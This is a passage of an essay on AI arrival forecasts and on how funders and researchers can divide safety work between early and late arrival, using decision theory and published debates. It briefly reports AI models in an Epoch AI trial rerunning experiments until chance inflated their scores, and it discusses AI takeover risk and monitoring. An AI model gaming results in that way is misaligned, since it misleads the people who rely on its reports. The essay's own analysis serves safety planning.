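Some technologies arrived much sooner than their inventors expected. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wilbur made the remark after the 1901 season, when their gliders produced far less lift than the published tables predicted. That winter they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and found out what was wrong.

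Nuclear fission surprised experts too. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had pioneered splitting atoms, dismissed getting power from them as "moonshine". In early 1939 Enrico Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. His team started the first reactor in December 1942, and by 1954 a Soviet reactor was supplying electricity to a grid.

People remember these forecasts, like Bhabha's, because they failed so badly. Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake, since things with a 10% chance do happen. We can't use these examples to estimate how often a technology arrives early, but they do show that expert pessimism can be out of date within two or three years.

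Fission also offers a rival model of how AI might progress. Each split nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, and once each fission causes more than one other on average, the reaction grows by itself. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think AI research has a similar threshold, beyond which each improvement leads to another at least as large. METR's figures suggest that AI now contributes to its own progress, but a single estimate of the current speed-up can't show whether it has passed that threshold.

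### The conditions on AI dates

The new AI dates are conditional, as the 1976 fusion plan was. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they said so at the time, so the assumption is not an excuse added afterwards. Unlike the fusion planners, they hope this assumption proves wrong. They want companies to pause or slow development of the most capable models because they do not think the companies are on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said he hopes for a slowdown.

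As with the fusion plan, a planner has to multiply the chance that advanced AI arrives if there is no slowdown by the chance of no slowdown, then add the smaller chance that it arrives despite one. Its arrival also depends on investment. A financial crash could delay AI much as budget cuts delayed fusion, though revenue from existing models would reduce the effect.

Forecasts can also affect when a technology arrives. Predictions that fusion was near attracted money, which if anything brought a working plant closer. Forecasts of imminent AI also attract money, but governments that believe them may intervene, and that could delay AI past the predicted date.

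### How much the analogy can bear

The fusion record is a reasonable warning that projects tend to take longer than their builders expect. The National Ignition Facility took three times as long as Dean had forecast, and computer chess took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had forecast. A forecast made in November 2026 for the end of 2027 has a horizon of 13 months. If it slipped by the same factors, it would come true roughly between early 2030 and early 2031, and OpenAI's target of March 2028 would move to 2031 or 2032. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Simon's 1965 forecast has already taken more than three times as long as he predicted without clearly coming true. But when a horizon is this short, even a delay proportional to fusion's would leave little time for safety research.

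The average slip in fusion's dates cannot be used in the same way. It summarises forecasts that mostly moved later, over decades when reactors earned nothing and could not speed up their own development. AI dates have moved both earlier and later, sometimes by years within a few months, so nobody can say that AI recedes by half a year or a whole year with each year that passes. This volatility makes any single date doubtful, including the early ones from November 2026. A wide range like Ord's, with more weight on the next few years than Ord gave them before METR's report, is better supported than either 2027 or "always thirty years away".

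The analogy may also apply to controlling AI rather than building it. The United States set off its first full thermonuclear explosion in 1952, so physicists achieved uncontrolled fusion quickly. The forecasts that receded were for controlled fusion. If powerful AI resembles the bomb and aligned AI resembles the reactor, the fusion record suggests that aligning AI could take much longer than making it powerful. The record doesn't show that alignment is as hard as confining a plasma, but safety researchers should not take fusion's delays as a sign that they have plenty of time.

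## How can a plan be chosen when the arrival date is unknown?

American fusion planners often picked a date and designed a programme to meet it. People who plan AI safety research have no such date, because transformative AI could plausibly arrive next year, in the 2040s or never. They can still compare plans by expected value, which weights a plan's results by the probability of each arrival date. Or they can use minimax regret, which selects the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. They can also test a plan against many possible futures (robust decision making) or pay to put off part of the decision (real options).

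An invented example shows how these methods differ. A funder with a fixed budget for safety research is choosing among three plans. The all-early plan pays only for work that is useful within about three years, such as tests for the next generation of models. The all-late plan pays for doctorates and new research fields, and the mixed plan funds some of both. Payoffs measure the good each plan does in each case, in arbitrary units.

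| | Early | Late | Never | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 50% | 15% | |
| All-early plan | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5.15 |
| All-late plan | 1 | 9 | 2 | 5.15 |
| Mixed plan | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6.25 |

The all-early plan does more good if AI arrives late than the all-late plan does if AI arrives early. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects real research to follow this pattern, according to a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The payoffs in the never case are above zero because some of the research would improve existing AI systems. Real payoffs depend on leverage, which is hard to estimate, so the example can show how the methods work but not which plan to fund.

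### Weighting by probability

The expected value of the mixed plan is 0.35 × 7 + 0.50 × 7 + 0.15 × 2 = 6.25. The other two plans each come to 5.15, so a funder who trusts these probabilities should choose the mixed plan.

Other probabilities would change the answer. Compared with the mixed plan, the all-early plan gains 3 points if AI arrives early, but loses 4 if it arrives late and 1 if it never arrives. It therefore wins when

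3 × P(early) > 4 × P(late) + P(never).

If the funder rules out the never case, the all-early plan is best when the probability of early arrival is above 4/7 (about 57%). Compared with the mixed plan, the all-late plan scores 2 points more if AI arrives late and 6 points fewer if it arrives early, so it is best when late arrival is more than three times as likely as early arrival.

Recent forecasts fall on both sides of these limits. Ord's forecast from earlier in 2026 gives roughly a 10% chance of early arrival, 80% of late arrival and 10% of no arrival. Under that forecast, the all-late plan is best, scoring 7.5 against 6.5 for the mixed plan. The AI Futures Project's highest estimate, in November, was a 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that counts as transformative AI, the all-early plan is best. A funder who hasn't decided which forecaster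 to believe can't yet choose a plan by expected value.

There is still a strong theoretical case for the method. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The theorem shows that people whose choices are consistent in certain reasonable ways act as if they had given every scenario a probability and were maximising expected utility, which is expected value adjusted for their attitude to risk. But it doesn't determine which probabilities they should use.

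In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) warns against "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. Manski thinks researchers make such predictions because the public and other scientists reward clear answers. As a result, experts who start from different assumptions often contradict each other with great confidence. A funder who treated either AI forecast above as exact would be choosing one set of assumptions over another, probably without noticing.

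### Limiting regret

Minimax regret does not require probabilities. For each case, the funder calculates a plan's regret by subtracting its payoff from the highest payoff that any plan achieves.

| | Regret if early | Regret if late | Regret if never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-early plan | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All-late plan | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed plan | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The funder then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the mixed plan. Savage introduced this rule in 1951, and researchers have since proposed it for flood defences and waste management. Anderson and Zachary note that it appeals to public bodies partly because a fixed procedure protects them from accusations of favouritism.

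A cruder rule, maximin, compares plans only by their worst payoffs. Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", according to Manski (2019) in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. In the example, the all-early and mixed plans both have their worst payoffs in the never case, where the choice of plan hardly matters. Comparing plans by regret is more sensible because it gives weight to the cases where the choice makes a big difference.

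A planner who ignores probabilities can do nearly as well as one who uses them. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for planners who minimised the worst cost and 0.329 for those who minimised the largest regret. It would have been 0.325 for a planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely. But the difference can be larger when one scenario is much more likely than the others. With Ord's probabilities, minimax regret still selects the mixed plan, whose expected value is one point lower than the best plan's.

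The rule's choice also depends heavily on which scenarios and plans are listed. Removing the never case from the table would not change any plan's largest regret, so that case has no effect on the choice under minimax regret. Adding a plan can also change the choice between two existing ones, even if the new plan is rejected. Suppose the funder has only the all-early and all-late plans, and prefers all-early because its largest regret is 6 rather than 9. Someone then proposes a project that would produce 13 points of benefit if AI arrived late and none if it never arrived, but would do 5 points of harm if it arrived early. Its largest regret is 15, so the funder rejects it. But the greatest benefit listed for late arrival is now 13, which raises the all-early plan's largest regret to 10. The all-late plan's largest regret is still 9, so the funder switches to all-late.

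Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public contracts could exploit this. Manski replies that ignoring rejected options is not inherently good, and that the statistician Herman Chernoff, who raised the objection, gave hardly any argument for it. That is a fair answer to the theoretical objection, but it does not address the risk of manipulation. A funder who uses the rule should settle the list of plans before anyone knows whom it will favour, and remove any that could not realistically happen. If the mixed plan had been available, the rule would still have chosen it after the grand project was added, with a largest regret of 6.

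### When mixing is only an average

The mixed plan looks good partly because the example assumes that mixing works well. If the funder put half the money into each of the other plans and got half of each payoff, the mixed plan would pay 5.5, 6 and 1.5. Its expected value would fall to 5.15, the same as the others. Its largest regret would be 4.5, still lower than 6 or 9, so lower regret would be the only reason to choose it.

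Putting 60% of the money into the all-early plan would be better than an even split. If a share *s* goes to that plan, regret is 9(1 − *s*) if AI arrives early and 6*s* if it arrives late. The largest regret is lowest when these are equal, which happens when *s* is 60% and both are 3.6. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for two options. The lowest possible maximum regret is the product of the most that each option could lose to the other, divided by the sum of those two losses, which here is (9 × 6)/(9 + 6) = 3.6. As long as each option could turn out to be the better one, the minimax-regret choice is always a mixture of the two.

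Mixing plans for early and late arrival can do better than the average of the two when the first money spent on a problem does the most good. Ord gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Experts disagree about whether a volcano near a town will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan, but it should also start on the earthworks in case it has longer. The evacuation plan costs little compared with the earthworks, so the town can get most of the benefit of both.

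Mixing can also do worse than the average if projects are useless until they are complete, as a fusion reactor is. Suppose the mixed plan is worth the same amount *m* whether AI arrives early or late, and is still worth 2 if AI never arrives. With the original probabilities, it has the highest expected value only if *m* is above about 5.7, but its largest regret is smaller than any other plan's as long as *m* is above 4. Between 4 and about 5.7, the two methods lead to different choices, and the funder has to decide whether reducing the largest possible regret is worth a lower expected value.

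### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through hundreds of plausible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and look for changes that would prevent the failures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this with the usual approach, "predict-then-act", in which planners may never agree on a prediction and so do nothing, or may agree on one and have no plan if it turns out to be wrong.

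The American fusion planners of 1976 drew up a separate programme for each of five funding levels. A robust approach would have checked how a single programme fared at all five. They might then have noticed that their reference programme, a series of ever larger machines, would leave little of use if funding stopped halfway.

Suppose the funder in the example believes only that the chance of early arrival is between 20% and 50%, and the chance of never between 5% and 20%. Across all 496 combinations of whole percentage points, the mixed plan's expected value is never more than 0.3 below that of the best plan. The all-early plan falls up to 2.75 short and the all-late plan up to 2.5. So this funder can reject both extremes without a more precise forecast.

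The mixed plan is most vulnerable to a lower payoff for mixing. It loses its lead if that payoff drops from 7 to somewhere below 6, while changing the arrival date within these ranges hardly affects it. The funder would therefore learn more by checking whether a divided programme can do both jobs than by commissioning another forecast of when AI will arrive.

This method takes more work than the others because someone has to estimate how each plan performs in each future. It may also leave several plans to choose from, each with different weaknesses, and the planner must decide which weaknesses to accept. Mengesha recommends the method for AI companies' safety policies, which set clear conditions for releasing a model but prepare poorly for unexpected failures. The case for using it there is still theoretical, since Mengesha gives no example of an AI policy that it improved.

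### Paying to keep a choice open

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Economists apply the same idea to decisions that are expensive to reverse. If a project costs 5 and will certainly be worth 5, the right to do it later is worth nothing. If the project is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, the investor can wait and go ahead only if it is worth 8. This gives a gain of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, even though the project's average worth is still 5. The right to choose later is therefore worth more when the future is more uncertain.

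*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers companies that can install an AI system now, wait, or first pay for a small trial that teaches their staff how to use AI. The trial is better than waiting only if the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the trial's cost, so uncertainty alone does not justify one. Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later, because a system installed today may capture only a small share of future improvements. A more flexible system captures more of them, which makes early commitment safer. Safety researchers face a similar choice between methods that suit one type of model and methods that would carry over to its successors.

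In the invented example, a funder who could learn the arrival date before choosing would pick the best plan in every case and get 0.35 × 10 + 0.50 × 9 + 0.15 × 2 = 8.3 on average. That is 2.05 more than the mixed plan, so the funder should give up at most 2.05 to keep the choice open. A realistic signal is worth less. If a review could predict whether arrival will be early with 80% accuracy, a funder who followed the result would get 7.04 on average, so the review is worth up to 0.79. At 60% accuracy, the review would be worth nothing, because the funder would do best to choose the mixed plan whatever the result.

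These figures assume that waiting does no harm, but if AI arrives early, waiting uses up much of the available time. Even a perfect forecast would not be worth waiting for if the delay cut the all-early plan's payoff from 10 to about 4. Tewari notes that an option is only real if there will be a meaningful decision to make later. That is true for a company that can still buy AI next year, but it may not be true for a safety researcher who waits.

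Real options reasoning therefore favors starting small versions of slow projects rather than waiting. The Atomic Energy Commission in effect bought such an option in the early 1960s by keeping five fusion designs going, which made the later switch to the tokamak quicker. A safety funder could likewise support a few doctoral students in a neglected field, who could later train others if time allowed.

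### Which policies depend on the date?

Governments also have to decide how much to prepare before they know when transformative AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examine a common argument that governments should plan for early arrival because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s, before governments were ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, governments that had prepared in the 2020s would only have trained experts and learned to test AI systems sooner than necessary, and both would have been useful anyway.

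The argument against is that preparing too much does real harm that is hard to see. Money spent on unlikely scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Supporters of every extra measure can also point to a possible catastrophe, so the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending.

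The invented payoffs include this asymmetry, because the all-late plan's largest regret is 9 and the all-early plan's is only 6. But if the all-early plan included hasty regulation that made it do 1 point of harm when AI arrived late, instead of 3 points of good, its largest regret would be 10 and the asymmetry would be reversed. Whether preparing early is the safer mistake depends on what the preparation involves.

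Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and look for policies that do reasonably well no matter when AI arrives. They separate these from policies that make sense only for certain arrival dates, and recommend explicit triggers for reassessing the date-dependent ones. The table lists their main examples.

| Policy | When to act | Dependence on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, tests of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now | Low |
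| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously | Low |
| Security measures against dangerous abilities | When a model demonstrates the ability, even before its release | Moderate; plan for the earlier plausible dates |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Only if early arrival seems likely | High |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI | When the effects appear, using systems built in advance | High if job losses are sudden |

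The items in the first row are the easiest to justify because they are slow to build and useful in every case. Security measures are harder to justify. Sarma and colleagues want governments to assume the earlier plausible dates for these, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability would do far more harm than building tests too soon. This is the asymmetry argument again, but it is more convincing when applied to this narrower set of measures. For example, testing a model for its ability to help design a pathogen does little harm if the danger turns out to be years away.

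Employment policy shows the limits of waiting for evidence. Governments can watch wages and job losses and respond as they change, but only if the change takes years. New unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass unemployment before designing them will be late. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. They sorted the policies by judgement and do not estimate how much any of them would achieve.

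### Is it a mistake to minimise regret?

Ord thinks that fear of regret leads people to abandon valuable long-term projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines spending three and a half years on a book and then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel enormous regret, but that would not make writing the book a bad decision. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value. He argues that people should stop asking "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" and choose whatever is likely to do the most good.

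This is a good objection to decisions based on the feeling of regret, but it applies less well to the formal rule of minimax regret. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 point, and the book is worth 10 if AI takes more than five years to arrive and nothing otherwise. If there is an 80% chance of having that time, the book's expected value is 8. An author who chooses the book loses 1 point by that choice if AI arrives within five years, while an author who chooses the quick project loses 9 if it does not. Minimax regret therefore also favours the book. The feeling of regret misleads people because a wasted manuscript is easier to picture than the good an unwritten book would have done.

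The two methods can still favour different plans. With Ord's probabilities, maximising expected value favours the all-late plan, but minimax regret favours the mixed one. A planner with good reason to trust those probabilities should follow Ord and maximise expected value. The best argument for minimax regret is that many planners have no probabilities they can trust in this way. A government whose advisers put the chance of early arrival at anything from 10% to 65% cannot maximise expected value without first choosing among their estimates, and an average of the two figures would be no better supported than either one. Minimax regret lets that government choose a plan while its advisers still disagree.

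But the rule recommends the same plan whether early arrival is 5% or 60% likely, which makes it a poor choice when there is any useful evidence about that likelihood. Most planners have some evidence, though not enough to give a precise probability. They can rule out plans that do badly across the whole range of probabilities they find credible, then use regret to choose among the rest.

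## How should research effort be divided between early and late arrival?

A scenario's priority for research is its probability times its leverage, which is how much good an extra researcher would do if it happened. If early arrival is half as likely as late arrival, but an extra researcher would do three times as much good if arrival is early, the researcher should work on the early case. Forecasters argue mostly about the probabilities, but leverage matters just as much, and there is no agreement on whether it is higher for early or late arrival.

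### Two models from Oxford

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) that the value of an hour's work can change tenfold depending on when someone does it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. But some work, such as training or changing a field's direction, is worth more if done early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before it.

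Ord therefore recommended in 2014 a decade of planning, training and recruiting, with most research on specific dangers to follow. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade Ord described is now over. Researchers can now study the systems that worry them, and new recruits have less time to contribute, so by the same reasoning direct research deserves a larger share of effort than it did in 2014.

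Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the question into arithmetic. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the chance of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. One more unit of work is then worth less the more work the problem will get in total. A problem with a late deadline will probably get far more, which raises the value of work on the early one:

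value of early work ÷ value of late work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total late effort ÷ total early effort).

Relevance here means how well today's work fits the problem people will eventually face. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates and used the medians. They estimated that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50, that work on the nearer problem was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive ten times the effort. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 favours work on the nearer problem by a factor of about 3.3.

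A different model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost to a field today leaves it 1% larger for good. In that case, only past effort matters. The colleagues thought the later problem had already received three times as much effort as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. This makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

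The table keeps the 2015 estimates of effort and relevance but uses more recent probabilities. Arrival within three years counts as early.

| Probabilities used | Early ÷ late | Value ratio, direct work | Value ratio, work that attracts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' median, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 (10% early, 80% late) | 0.125 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| The invented funder (35% early, 50% late) | 0.7 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

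The models still disagree if we use Ord's probabilities, but both favour early work if we use the funder's. The other estimates are shaky, though. In the first model, combining everyone's lowest figures gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Nobody held all the extreme views at once, but the range is too wide for the model alone to settle much.

### What a success is worth

Leverage also depends on what happens after a danger is averted. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

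| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A current American company | Probably the United States, perhaps through a new company or the government | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Very fast | Slower | Slower still |
| State of the world | Much like today | A decade's experience of widespread AI | AI long established, with 20 more years of safety research |

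Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways to help. "Takeover impact" comes from making it less likely that AI seizes control, and "trajectory impact" from improving a future in which it does not:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover.

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power. To estimate how the value of the future varies with AI's arrival date, each researcher guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the events in the earlier rows have gone well.

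| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
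| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

A future with arrival in 2035 is therefore worth 1.29 times one with arrival in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. If the two dates were equally likely, a researcher should choose 2027 only if work aimed at it would cut the takeover risk by at least that much more. If 2027 were a third as likely as 2035, the work would have to cut the risk about four or five times as much. Arrival in 2045 does worse than 2035, mainly because the two researchers think authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. (The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to 0.16. The order of the dates stays the same.)

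Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on the earlier dates, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by 2027. Slower progress would also give funders more time to pay for research by AI systems while humans are still in control. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should tentatively aim at 2045, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work.

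Forethought labels the note as rough, and Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They name extreme concentration of power as the main factor lowering the value of early arrival, but that row alone in their table would make 2035 only 5% (Taylor) or 8% (MacAskill) better than 2027. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection, so the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are weak evidence. The table's structure is more useful, since anyone who compares dates only by how much risk can be removed is assuming that the futures saved are equally good.

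The note also helps to check Cotton-Barratt's tenfold gap in effort. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If safety research has grown at similar rates and continues to do so, the total done by the end of 2045 will be between 5 and 36 times the total done by the end of 2029. Ten is within that range, though growth may well stop before 2045.

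### The five-year book, recomputed

In March 2026, Ord argued for spreading effort across a wide range of arrival dates. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety may now be betting on it rather than just hedging against it. Such a bet would neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organisation or a research field. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. AI governance was barely a research field ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people.

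Late arrival would also change which projects make sense. By 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and AI methods may all be different, so researchers planning for late arrival should rely less on connections with today's leading companies. They should also be more open to policies that have no chance now, since mass unemployment, for example, could change what voters want.

Ord uses a five-year book as an example of a slow project, and it keeps 80% of its value under Ord's forecast. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival, because people's best options are often several times better than their next best.

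Later forecasts weaken the case for the book. The table's last column shows how much more good the book must do, if it comes out in time, than a quick project that is sure to finish.

| Forecast | Chance that AI comes first | Value the book keeps | Book must be better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, low end | At least 35% | At most 65% | At least 1.5 |
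| AI Futures Project, November 2026, high end | At least 65% | At most 35% | At least 2.9 |

The November figures cover only the period before 2028, so the chance over the full five years must be higher. If half the remaining probability fell between 2028 and the end of 2031, the high-end forecast would leave the book with 17.5% of its value, and it would need to be almost six times better. The thresholds also differ, since AI that beats top experts might arrive some time before AI that transforms the world.

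Even at 17.5%, a book ten times as good as the quick project would be the better choice. Ord's principle therefore still holds under the shorter forecasts, but it now supports only exceptional projects, whereas in March it also supported good ones. The 80% is slightly too high, because ideas take time to spread and it gives the book full credit even if AI arrives the day after the book's fifth anniversary. If the book needed ten years to have its full effect, it would keep only a little over half its value even on Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038.

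### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The most detailed reply to Ord came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought that most people, or at least most of the best researchers, should still focus on early arrival.

Part of the disagreement is about how likely early arrival is. Greenblatt put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If a five-year project is useful only when finished before that automation, these estimates halve its expected value. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar estimate, raising the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

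Greenblatt also argues that work on early arrival has more leverage. Researchers can aim better at a near date because less will have changed, and people reason more concretely about the near future. Work for early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more than work for late arrival does if AI comes early. And early arrival is more dangerous, which Greenblatt thinks usually makes work on it more valuable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the safety community had paid too much attention to overly optimistic scenarios, although much of the risk lies in the desperate ones.

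Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, so that effort achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. If the present chance of success is *p*, a small amount of extra effort raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. Danger therefore raises the leverage of extra effort only while success is still fairly likely. Someone who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless has a reason to work on the late case, where effort could still change the outcome.

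Greenblatt's claim about transfer is more plausible for researchers' skills than for their results. A researcher who spends 2027 testing that year's models will still know how to run good tests in 2035, although the 2027 tests may be useless by then. The claim also has exceptions. An AI company that believes arrival is close can use that belief to justify building the most capable models itself, which would do harm whenever AI arrived.

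Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should aim to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill give similar advice. Much of the dispute is therefore about which problem to work on, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the forecast.

### Can AI finish the slow research?

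So far, we have assumed that a project is worthless if it misses the deadline. Nesov (2025) disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. AI systems may soon be able to do alignment research, and people will have to tell them what to work on. An unfinished line of research gives the AI systems a starting point. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which problems matter. On this view, even for someone who expects AI within a few years, it can be worth making partial progress on a theory that humans alone would need decades to complete.

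Nesov has in mind agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Since then, AI models have become good at proving precisely stated mathematical claims, and by July 2026 they had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. This strengthens the argument for theories developed far enough to yield exact questions, but helps less with vague ideas that nobody yet knows how to state.

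Several people objected. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought that short timelines would still make slow research about ten times less useful. Working on theory takes time away from testing existing systems or working on policy, and a mistaken theory could lead the AI researchers astray. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument suits people who have already invested in theory.

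Suppose a slow project has a 35% chance of finishing in time, and AI can recover a tenth of its value if it doesn't. The project's expected value is then 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1, or about 42% of its full value, instead of 35%. If AI could recover half, the expected value would be about 68%. Nesov's argument therefore makes a large difference only if the handover to AI works well.

Nikola Jurkovic asked who would give the instructions. If the heads of AI companies don't respect a line of research, their AI systems probably won't pursue it, so researchers should work on their credibility as well as their theories. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could use the models that companies sell. But Lucas Teixeira pointed out that companies have far more computing power than outside researchers, and Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models. If progress is fast, a public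 model only 90 days behind could be much less capable. The handover therefore depends on access to models and computing power as much as on the quality of the unfinished work.

Trusting an AI researcher's results is a harder problem. When Epoch AI gave two models a whole research project, both reran nearly identical experiments until chance improved the score. In alignment research, an inflated result could persuade people to rely on a dangerous system. So the most useful thing to leave for an AI researcher may be a way to check its answers, such as a precise definition of success or a test that is hard to cheat.

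The prospect of AI help is also a reason to put off some work. Jurkovic suggests delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason not to delay too much. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models during 18 months of rapid progress. In the model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, so the company should give safety a larger share relative to customers at the start. Shifting computing power from customers to safety in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another.

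Gan assumed those starting figures, and the advice can change if safety research quickly becomes more productive, as Nesov and Jurkovic expect it to because of AI. A sensible compromise is to postpone the parts of a project that AI will clearly do more efficiently and to start now on whatever people need to supervise AI.

### Sorting research by lead time

The table sorts the main kinds of work by roughly how long they take to become useful. The lead times are judgements, and individual projects vary a lot.

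| Work | Lead time | Use if AI arrives early | Use if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models; monitoring AI systems and limiting their access | Months to two years | High | Tools go out of date, but skills last |
| Better training and human oversight of current models | One to three years | High if it works on the next few models | Depends on how much AI methods change |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | One to five years or more | Some tools are usable now | Potentially high |
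| Doctorates and training for new researchers | About five years | Low | High, since graduates can train others |
| New research fields and institutions, including in China | About ten years | Low | High |
| Agent foundations and other theory | A decade or more without AI help | Mostly as unfinished work for AI | Possibly guarantees that testing can't give |

Google DeepMind has openly chosen to concentrate on the faster kinds of safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put into effect quickly if it had to. They favour methods that fit into its existing training process. They write that more theoretical approaches might offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also leave new risks from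 superintelligence to future work. This makes sense for a company that will have to secure its next model in any case, but if every group reasoned this way, nobody would do the slower research.

There seems to be no good count of how the field divides its effort. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that late arrival had received about three times as much work as early arrival, and Cotton-Barratt suspected that the field was neglecting early arrival. Ord now suspects that it is neglecting late arrival, but admits that the full range of work is hard to see. Both could have been right at the time, since forecast timelines have become much shorter since 2015. A survey asking research groups when they expect each project to become useful would be cheap and would show funders which kind of work is short of people.

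### One researcher and the whole field

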